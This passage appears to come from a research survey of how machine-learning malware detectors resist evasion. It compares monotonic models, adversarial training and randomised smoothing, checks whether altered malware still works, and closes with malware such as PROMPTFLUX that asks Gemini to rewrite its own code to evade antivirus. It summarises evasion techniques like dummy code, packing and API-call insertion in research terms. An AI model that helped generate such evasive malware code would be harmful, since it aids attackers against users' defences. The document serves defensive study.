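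Attackers often find it hard to remove a feature, but they may be able to hide it easily, as they do with run-time lookup and packing. Hiding a feature lowers its value, which violates the first condition, so the guarantee no longer applies.

Monotonic detectors assume that adding content to a file never lowers a feature's value, but EMBER includes proportions, which can fall when an attacker adds content. When Gimenez and colleagues trained a monotonic network on EMBER features, it resisted all eight of their attacks for only 71.5% of malware samples, compared with 82.0% for an ordinary network. A monotonic model trained on unsuitable features can therefore be both less accurate and easier to evade.

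With the paper's own 40 features, whose values an attacker can't easily lower, the monotonic network and an ordinary network both resisted every attack in this test. But the monotonic network was much worse at detection, with a 69.0% chance of scoring a random malicious file above a random harmless one, compared with 89.9% for the ordinary network. The monotonic restriction therefore provided a guarantee but no measurable extra protection.

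Gimenez and colleagues then tried to learn suitable features automatically. Their system, ERDALT, used 1,033 altered malware files to look for combinations of features that the alterations never lower, such as the combined count of two interchangeable calls, and fed these combinations to a monotonic network. With EMBER features, it resisted the attacks for 96.0% of samples and ranked malicious files above harmless ones 93.0% of the time, slightly more often than the ordinary network (91.6%). This is a much better compromise, but resistance isn't guaranteed, because an attacker may use an alteration that the examples did not include.

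### What monotonic models cost on Android

Herzog and colleagues compared several ordinary detectors with monotonic versions to measure the drawbacks of monotonicity. They tested the detectors on Android apps over 30 months, from July 2022 to December 2024, and gave them 400 newly labeled apps each month.

| Type of detector | F-measure, ordinary | F-measure, monotonic | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|
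| DREBIN (linear) | 30.5% | 23.6% | 23% |
| Boosted trees | 38.1% | 23.9% | 37% |
| Simple neural network | 37.5% | 13.1% | 65% |
| New design (MalSets) | 48.1% | 38.4% | 20% |

None of five attacks, including one with full knowledge of the detector, evaded a monotonic version. The full-knowledge attack evaded the ordinary version of the new design 96.5% of the time. The monotonic result was certain in advance, because all five attacks only added content, which cannot lower a monotonic detector's malware score. Herzog and colleagues excluded removal and obfuscation from the test, and they call removing malicious features without breaking the malware an open problem.

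The new design loses less because of how it combines features. It turns each of an app's strings into a list of numbers and, for each position in the list, keeps the largest value that any string produces. An added string can raise that maximum but can't lower it, so only the last step of the model needs non-negative weights. An ordinary network adds the values up instead. When only its last step was restricted, the full-knowledge attack still succeeded every time, and the F-measure fell from 37.5% to 17.5%.

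The new design also uses every string in an app instead of a fixed list of 10,000. If a harmless app has every feature the detector extracts from a malicious one, a monotonic model must score the harmless app at least as high, so it can't flag the malware without also flagging the harmless app. Herzog and colleagues found that this problem affected 32% of malware with the fixed list but only 3% when the detector could use every string. More detailed features therefore reduce the trade-off between missed malware and false alarms in a monotonic detector.

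MalSets scored higher than ten of the twelve existing detectors in the comparison, most of which offered no guarantee. Its F-measure of 38.4% is still low, but the test was hard for every detector because only about a tenth of the apps were malicious and the malware kept changing.

### Spreading the weight over more features

Demontis and colleagues applied a milder restriction to DREBIN, limiting the size of each weight but not its sign. If an attacker changes K yes/no features of a linear model, the score can fall by at most K times the largest weight. Their method reduced the largest weight from about 2.5 to 0.5, so the largest possible drop in score from a single change was about a fifth of what it had been.

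At a 1% false positive rate, an attacker with full knowledge of DREBIN could reduce its detection rate to 60% by changing two features. When the detector's weights were spread more evenly across features, the attacker had to change fifteen to get the same result. The more even weights made detection of unaltered malware only slightly worse.

Fifteen changes are not many for an attacker who can copy whole blocks of code from harmless apps. In Herzog and colleagues' tests, which allowed up to 100 added pieces of code, the full-knowledge attack evaded this detector every time. Demontis and colleagues acknowledge that encryption can defeat it, and that after enough changes the features of malicious and harmless apps become almost identical, at which point no choice of weights can separate them.

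### Training on altered malware

Adversarial training means retraining a detector on malware altered to evade it. *Effectiveness of Adversarial Examples and Defenses for Malware Classification* (2019) evaluated twelve attacks and four defences. Most defences borrowed from image recognition worked poorly on malware, but adversarial training was an exception.

Adversarial training can work well against attacks the designer has anticipated. According to *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?*, Lucas and colleagues showed in 2023 that it can make detectors that read raw bytes more robust to three older attacks. One changed or appended bytes that never run, another replaced instructions with equivalent ones, and the third moved pieces of code and filled the gaps with no-ops. The title of the group's 2024 paper, *Training Robust ML-based Raw-Binary Malware Detectors in Hours, Not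 Months*, suggests that the training can be slow.

More recently, Herzog and colleagues simulated an attacker who altered every malicious app with full knowledge of that month's detector. Some of the altered apps then entered the next round of training. The attack success rate against DRMD, the best existing detector on unaltered apps, fell from 100% to 26%, while the rate against DREBIN stayed at 100%. This attacker could adapt to each new version of the detector, so DRMD's improvement is more convincing than one against a fixed set of altered files. However, DRMD's F-measure fell from 43.6% to 32.3%, below that of MalSets.

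The April 2026 study of drift-adaptive detectors, which update themselves as malware changes, tested how far such training carries over from one attack to another. Its detector, AdvDA, turns each Windows file into an image and classifies it with a neural network first trained on ordinary pictures. Each month, AdvDA trains on a fixed set of older files and 500 newly labeled ones to find features that work for both groups. The researchers then tested it on malware from the following month.

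The tests used a feature-space attack, which made tiny changes to the image's pixels with full knowledge of the network, and MalGuise, which altered real files using only the detector's score. The table gives averages over five months.

| Training | Evaded by the stronger pixel attack | Evaded by MalGuise | Unaltered malware caught | Hours per update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 100% | 12.9% | 70.3% | 0.24 |
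| Weak pixel changes | 75.9% | 13.8% | 66.6% | 0.90 |
| Strong pixel changes | 12.1% | 10.2% | 57.5% | 0.90 |
| New malware altered by MalGuise | 100% | 5.1% | 70.0% | 0.76 |
| New and old malware altered by MalGuise | 100% | 3.2% | 31.3% | 18.40 |

Training the detector on images with altered pixels protected it against pixel attacks, provided that the changes in training were as strong as those in the attack. This training made little difference against real altered files, much as Dyrmishi's team had found with altered feature vectors. Keeping conserved features fixed helped the PDF detectors, but ordinary pixel changes are made without regard to what a program needs to run.

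Training on new malware altered by the MalGuise attack cut the attack's success rate by more than half, with almost no loss of detection. But MalGuise had evaded the undefended detector only 12.9% of the time, so there was little to gain, and results varied considerably from month to month. Also training on altered versions of the older malware lowered the rate by another two percentage points, but the detector then missed more than two thirds of unaltered malware. Retraining against *PhantomCall* helped one detector far more than the other two.

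The undefended detector's resistance is the most surprising result. MalGuise evaded MalConv more than 90% of the time on the same malware, so the attack itself worked. The researchers think that MalGuise changes only small parts of the image, while the network relies on its overall pattern, but they did not test this explanation. Park and colleagues' tests showed that image networks are not robust in general.

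The 12.9% figure may also be too low for malware in general. To compare the detectors fairly, the researchers attacked only malware that every detector caught, including the one that caught just 31.3%. This excluded the malware that was hardest to recognise and probably easiest to push below the threshold.

### Voting over incomplete copies

Randomised smoothing has the detector read only a random part of a file at a time, so a small change to the file should rarely matter. *RS-Del* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2023) uses this idea to prove that no small set of byte changes can alter a verdict.

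The method works as follows:

1. Make a copy of the file and delete each byte with probability p, for example 99.5%. A file of 250,000 bytes shrinks to about 1,250.
2. Let a neural network, trained on files shortened in this way, classify the copy.
3. Repeat this with on the order of a thousand random copies and take the majority verdict.
4. Estimate the share of all possible copies that would vote for this verdict. To be cautious, use a lower bound μ that is very unlikely to exceed the true share.
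5. Calculate how many bytes an attacker could edit before the majority might change.

An edit can influence a copy only if some trace of it survives the deletions. If the attacker edits r bytes, all traces disappear from a share p^r of the copies. Those copies look just like copies of the original file, so their votes stay the same. In the worst case, every other copy changes its vote. The original verdict then still has a share of at least

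μ − (1 − p^r)

and it remains the majority as long as this is at least 1/2. The largest r that satisfies the condition is the certified radius:

r = ⌊log(1.5 − μ) / log p⌋

The brackets mean rounding down. With p = 0.995 and μ = 0.8, the radius is 71 bytes. Even a unanimous vote can't raise it above 138 bytes, so a much larger radius requires deleting more of the file. Huang and colleagues found on two sets of Windows programs that deleting more eventually reduces accuracy.

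| Test set | Bytes deleted | Accuracy | Median certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sleipnir2 | None, ordinary detector | 98.9% | None |
| Sleipnir2 | 99% | 98.1% | 68 bytes |
| Sleipnir2 | 99.5% | 96.5% | 137 bytes |
| Sleipnir2 | 99.9% | 83.7% | 688 bytes |
| VTFeed | None, ordinary detector | 98.9% | None |
| VTFeed | 97% | 92.1% | 22 bytes |
| VTFeed | 99% | 86.9% | 68 bytes |

A detector can lose 99.5% of every file and still be right 96.5% of the time. Accuracy fell much more on VTFeed, a collection from VirusTotal, where a radius of 68 bytes reduced it by 12 percentage points.

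The radius is an edit distance, the smallest number of single-byte insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one file into another. The certificate covers every file within that distance, regardless of what the attacker knows or how they choose the edits. The distance does not measure changes in behaviour. Changing one byte may make a file crash, and a file thousands of bytes away may behave exactly like the original. Adding a 200-byte function that does nothing would exceed a radius of 137 bytes, and packing changes most of the file.

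The median radius of 137 bytes was about 0.06% of the file's size. The drift-adaptive study let MalGuise add up to 5%, roughly 90 times as much. However, Huang and colleagues found that 83% of matches with a widely used set of hand-written detection rules depended on fewer than 128 bytes. A certificate of this size therefore protects against changes that would defeat many signatures.

Designers can adjust the method to suit malware. If the detector flags a file even when only a minority of the copies look malicious, the median radius for malware rises to as much as 582 bytes. Huang and colleagues found settings that did this without lowering accuracy. Designers can also use a disassembler to group the bytes into instructions. The certificate then counts edited instructions instead of bytes, which is closer to what an attacker adds.

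Smoothing also gave some protection beyond the certified distance. Huang and colleagues ran six published attacks without limiting the number of edits, and modified those that needed full knowledge of the model so that they targeted the smoothed detector. Four of the six attacks succeeded less often against the smoothed detector than against the ordinary one. The success rate of the attack that moves pieces of code fell by 20 percentage points.

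### Random noise and attackers who adapt

In *Towards Certified Malware Detection*, Giri, Nicolazzo and colleagues (2026) applied smoothing to features instead of bytes. They divided the 2,381 EMBER features into groups of about 50. For each file, their detector makes 50 versions of the feature list, each with some groups set to zero and random noise added to some of the remaining features. It classifies each version and takes a majority vote. They trained the detector on malware altered in the same way.

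Under the heaviest noise, which affected 40% of the feature groups, the smoothed detector caught 99.62% of malware, while an ordinary one caught 86.97%. Both caught more than 99.7% on undisturbed files, so smoothing did not noticeably reduce detection there.

Giri and colleagues also altered real malware with a program that rewrites instructions. The ordinary detector still caught 99.80% of these files, and the smoothed one caught 99.86%. Most of the alterations had barely changed the EMBER features, so the defence had almost nothing to counteract. The ordinary detector did worse only when the researchers also added random noise to the altered files' features. The paper concludes that the rewriting significantly degraded the ordinary detector, but its results do not support this.

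Random noise is a poor substitute for an attacker who adapts, because it pushes scores in both directions, while an attacker keeps only the changes that lower the score. Rosenberg's team found that chosen API calls evaded a network far more often than random ones. Giri and colleagues' own test with MalConv is even clearer evidence, because the noise caused no evasion at all. When they corrupted 40% of the bytes, the ordinary version of MalConv caught 100% of the malware, but its accuracy fell to 65.54% because it also flagged a large share of the harmless files.

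A certificate could close this gap, because it covers the worst change within its radius and not just a typical one. Giri and colleagues calculate the radius as

R = σ Φ⁻¹(p)

where σ is the strength of the noise, p is a cautious estimate of the majority's share of the vote, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. In their example, 90 votes out of 100 give p ≈ 0.78 and, with σ = 0.3, a radius of about 0.23. The formula comes from work on images in which every input value receives noise. Here most features receive none and some groups become zero, so it is doubtful that the guarantee carries over.

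Even a valid radius of 0.23 would be hard to interpret, because it measures distance between lists of features and not between programs. One EMBER feature is the file size in bytes. Unless the detector rescales this feature, adding one byte to the file changes it by 1, more than four times the radius.

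## Whether laboratory results carry over to real products and attacks

A robustness figure applies only to the attack, detector, detection threshold and malware collection tested. If one attack evades a detector 20% of the time, a better attack might succeed more often. The 20% may also be too high if some of the altered programs no longer work.

The attack success rate also leaves out malware that the detector missed from the start. Suppose one detector catches 95% of unaltered malware, and an attack lets half of what it catches escape detection. Another detector catches only 17%, but the attack never succeeds against it. The attack success rate is 50% for the first detector and zero for the second, yet the first still catches 47.5% of the altered malware and the second only 17%. Readers therefore also need the detection rate on unaltered malware.

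### Whether the altered programs still work

*DroidBreaker* reviewed ten earlier attacks that altered real Android apps. None of the earlier teams had compared each app's API calls before and after alteration. Most had checked little more than whether the apps could install and start.

The researchers ran pairs of original and altered apps on a real phone for four minutes each. An altered app passed if it didn't crash, ran none of the added API calls, and still made every monitored call the original made.

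They first tried the attack by Pierazzi's team, which adds code from harmless apps behind conditions that are never true. The published software built only 4 of 100 altered apps against DREBIN and none against its hardened version, because the conditions were incompatible with the tool that inserted the code. After the researchers fixed this, the software built all 100 apps, but none of the 50 they ran worked, because the tool had also added faulty copies of Android's own code. A second repair fixed that.

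The table also covers ADE, a 2020 attack, and AdvDroidZero, a 2023 attack that needs no knowledge of the detector's design. ADE could not build any apps from the researchers' malware, so the researchers tested apps that ADE's creators had published.

| Attack | Passed basic checks | Ran without errors | Also made the original's API calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pierazzi's, as published | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
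| Pierazzi's, after both repairs | 100 of 100 | 50 of 50 | 32 of 50 |
| ADE | 100 of 100 | 20 of 50 | 8 of 50 |
| AdvDroidZero | 66 of 100 | 42 of 50 | 28 of 50 |
| DroidBreaker | 100 of 100 | 50 of 50 | 46 of 50 |

(The paper's text gives 38 instead of 32 for the repaired attack.)

The researchers corrected the success rates by multiplying them by the share of apps that passed the full test. AdvDroidZero's rate against DREBIN fell from 84% to 48% on older apps and from 31% to 18% on newer ones. The correction assumes that apps evading detection break as often as the others.

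The failure counts may be somewhat too high. Old research software often depends on particular versions of other tools, as this attack did. The test can also fail an app that works. In two of DroidBreaker's own four failures, the monitoring tool couldn't record all the calls. But an app could also pass without its malicious code running, if that code waits more than four minutes to start.

Earlier success rates on Android were therefore probably too high, but DroidBreaker's own attack still evaded four detectors between 78% and 92% of the time after the same correction. Broken programs are less of a problem for some Windows attacks, since at least 86% of the *PhantomCall* files that researchers ran kept their behaviour.

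### Thresholds, feedback and sample size

A loose threshold makes a detector look more robust. In the *DroidBreaker* tests on older apps, more than a quarter of DREBIN's alarms were false. A company would probably need a stricter threshold, which would make evasion even easier. In a study that proposes a defence, a loose threshold exaggerates how well the defence would work in practice.

DroidBreaker's attacker could see the detectors' scores. The researchers also tried the attack on VirusTotal, where the attacker could see how many of about 70 scanners flagged each version of an app. That number works much like a score, so the attacker learned more than they would have from a single product's verdict.

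After the attack, the average share of VirusTotal scanners that flagged an app fell from 27% to 13%. But just signing the original apps with a new certificate lowered it to 22%, so more than a third of the drop required no change to the code.

A test of a defence also means little if the attacker does not try to evade it. For example, the rule that caught nearly all the *PhantomCall* files mostly failed once the attacker linked the dummy functions. A company might also block customers who submit many similar files. *DroidBreaker* leaves attacks on such defences to future work.

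Results from small samples are imprecise. If 32 of 50 apps pass a test, the true share could plausibly be from 50% to 76%. Even if none of 100 malware samples evades a detector, up to about 3% of similar malware might. These estimates hold only if the samples are independent, which variants of one family are not. Kucuk and Yan's comparison of three classifiers used only one malware program. In the VirusTotal test, the number of scanners flagging an app fell from 23 to 8 for the Joker family but only from 22 to 15 for another family, so the choice of families can change the average considerably.

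### Learned models and antivirus products in 2018

Fleshman, Raff and colleagues (2018), in *Static Malware Detection & Subterfuge*, compared two machine-learning models, MalConv and one that used byte n-grams, with four commercial antivirus products. Licence terms prevented the researchers from naming the products.

The researchers made up to ten random changes to each of 1,000 malicious files, such as adding an unused import or extra bytes, without affecting what the program did. Only 3 files evaded the n-gram model and 20 evaded MalConv, while between 130 and 783 evaded each antivirus product.

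The learned models had an advantage because they flagged 7.9% and 9.3% of harmless files, compared with 0.6% to about 6% for the products. This can't explain the whole gap, since the product that 783 files evaded also flagged 5.7% of harmless files. The products might also have caught more of the altered malware in normal use, because the researchers turned off the products' cloud features to keep the files private and scanned the files without running them.

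Random changes are also an easy test for a detector. MalGuise, which selects its changes rather than making them at random, later evaded MalConv far more often, even at a much stricter threshold. The 2018 result is therefore better evidence that some antivirus products relied on fragile signatures than that learned models are robust.

Fleshman and colleagues then packed both the malicious and the harmless files with a common tool.

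| Detector | Malware caught, unpacked | Malware caught, packed | Harmless flagged, unpacked | Harmless flagged, packed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Byte n-grams | 98.7% | 95.0% | 7.9% | 25.2% |
| MalConv | 97.2% | 92.2% | 9.3% | 31.9% |
| Product 1 | 99.5% | 60.8% | 5.7% | 3.0% |
| Product 2 | 64.9% | 56.5% | 0.6% | 0.7% |
| Product 3 | 80.5% | 57.6% | 1.5% | 0.9% |
| Product 4 | 91.9% | 95.2% | 6.2% | 6.6% |

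The learned models still caught most packed malware, but they also flagged at least a quarter of the packed harmless files. This supports the suspicion that such models treat packing itself as a sign of malware. Product 4 probably unpacked the files before checking them.

Product 4 also did best when the researchers inserted malicious code into 13,560 harmless programs, mostly by reusing instructions already in them. The share of these files that it flagged rose by 22.1 percentage points, compared with 0.4 and 1.2 points for the learned models. Fleshman and colleagues suspect that Product 4's developers had prepared for this method. An n-gram model trained to recognise the method was 97.6% accurate, so the original models had usable features but lacked suitable training examples.

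### From the sandbox to users' machines

Detectors that use recorded behaviour can fail in practice even if nobody tries to evade them. In *ML-Based Behavioral Malware Detection Is Far From a Solved Problem*, Kaya, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested three designs on about a million recordings that a security company's software made on users' Windows computers between January and July 2018. The recordings covered about 900 malicious and 25,000 harmless programs that the company's earlier checks could not classify.

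The table shows the results for the best design at a 1% false positive rate.

| Recordings used for training | Recordings used for testing | Malware caught |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | Sandbox | About 95% |
| Sandbox | Users' machines | About 17% |
| Users' machines | Users' machines | About 49% |

Part of the drop comes from the choice of programs. Signatures and static models deal with the easy cases first, so the behavioural detector gets only the hard ones. When Kaya and colleagues adjusted the mix of programs in the sandbox test to reflect this, detection fell from 95% to about 60%.

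A detector trained on sandbox recordings also learns patterns that do not hold elsewhere. Malware that detects a sandbox often stops early and leaves a short recording, so the model learns to treat short recordings as suspicious. This clue disappears on users' machines, where there is no sandbox to make the malware stop. Related malware samples behave almost identically in one sandbox, while a single program can behave very differently on different people's computers. Even switching to another company's sandbox reduced one model's detection rate from 95.0% to 60.7%.

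Better training methods raised the two lower rates in the table only to about 22% and 52%. The test set contained only about 400 malicious programs, and the researchers used it to select the best settings, so even these results may be slightly optimistic. The malware is from 2018, and a current detector might do better or worse.

To attack sandbox-trained classifiers, Rosenberg's team added dummy API calls to malware that the classifiers had detected. Given these results, similar classifiers on users' machines might miss much of that malware even without the dummy calls.

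### What several layers can catch

Kaya and colleagues describe a typical antivirus product that first applies blocklists and signatures, then a static model, then monitoring of the program as it runs. Each layer handles only the programs that the earlier ones could not classify.

A later detection layer can catch altered malware because few alterations affect every kind of evidence. Dead code may get ransomware past a static model, but the ransomware still has to encrypt documents when it runs, and a behavioural detector may detect this. By then the program has started, so the product may only be able to limit the damage.

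How much a behavioural detector adds to a static model depends on whether the two miss the same programs. Suppose the static model misses 40 of 100 altered malware programs. If the behavioural detector catches 95% of those 40, only 2 get through. If it catches 49%, about 20 do, and if it catches 17%, about 33 do. The sandbox results suggest the first outcome, but the results from users' machines are closer to the other two. A second layer can also add false alarms. If each layer wrongly flags 1% of harmless programs, the two together may flag up to 2%.

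Little direct evidence exists on how well complete products withstand altered malware. MalGuise evaded five commercial products less often than it evaded research detectors. Extra layers, better training data or a different static model could explain the difference. Kaya and colleagues wanted to test a whole chain of detectors but couldn't, because they had the recordings but could find fewer than 10% of the program files. Security companies have both but rarely publish them.

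### Malware that uses language models

Some malware authors now use language models to alter their code. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (November 2025) describes PROMPTFLUX, a malicious Windows script that prompts Google's Gemini model for new versions of its own code to evade antivirus software. One variant requests a complete rewrite every hour. Older metamorphic viruses also rewrote themselves, but they contained the code to do so, while PROMPTFLUX depends on an outside service. Google says it has disabled the assets associated with the malware.

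PROMPTFLUX was still experimental. Its developer had switched off the function that would replace its code with a new version, and Google Threat Intelligence Group found no sign that the samples could break into a victim's computer. A Russian government-backed group used a second program, PROMPTSTEAL, in real attacks on Ukraine. However, PROMPTSTEAL used a language model to write commands for collecting documents and system information, not to disguise its own code.

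Dummy code written by language models has since appeared in real attacks. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) describes two malware families, CANFAIL and LONGSTREAM, used against Ukrainian organisations. CANFAIL contains large blocks of filler, labelled in comments as unused. LONGSTREAM contains 32 separate checks of whether the computer is on daylight saving time. These cases show that attackers consider dummy code worth adding, but Google gives no detection rates with and without it.

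AI-enabled malware still seems to be rare. *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (McBroom, 2026) examined 405 malware samples with some connection to AI. Only 12 had appeared on computers protected by Palo Alto Networks' products, and about 97% existed only in sandboxes and on VirusTotal. McBroom concludes that AI changes how attackers write malware but doesn't help it evade detection, and reports that the company's products blocked every sample targeting a customer.

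McBroom works for Unit 42, the research group of Palo Alto Networks, which sells those products. Unit 42's data cover only the company's customers, and the collection can't include malware that nobody has detected or connected with AI. Kovacs (2026) reports in *AI Speeds Up Malware Development, Not Its Success Rate* that Unit 42 searched its records for each sample's hash, a short code calculated from a file's exact contents. A rewritten copy has a different hash, so this search could miss malware that rewrites itself, as PROMPTFLUX was meant to do.

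The total of 405 also includes programs that only imitate a well-known AI brand, so the share that reached real computers is a poor measure of how often AI-altered malware succeeds. Twelve samples are also too few to support a strong claim about blocking. Even if they were a random sample of such malware, a product that missed a fifth of it would block all 12 about 7% of the time.

The count may also soon be out of date. By November 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reported that attackers were increasingly moving from simple prompts to systems of several AI agents that work on their own.
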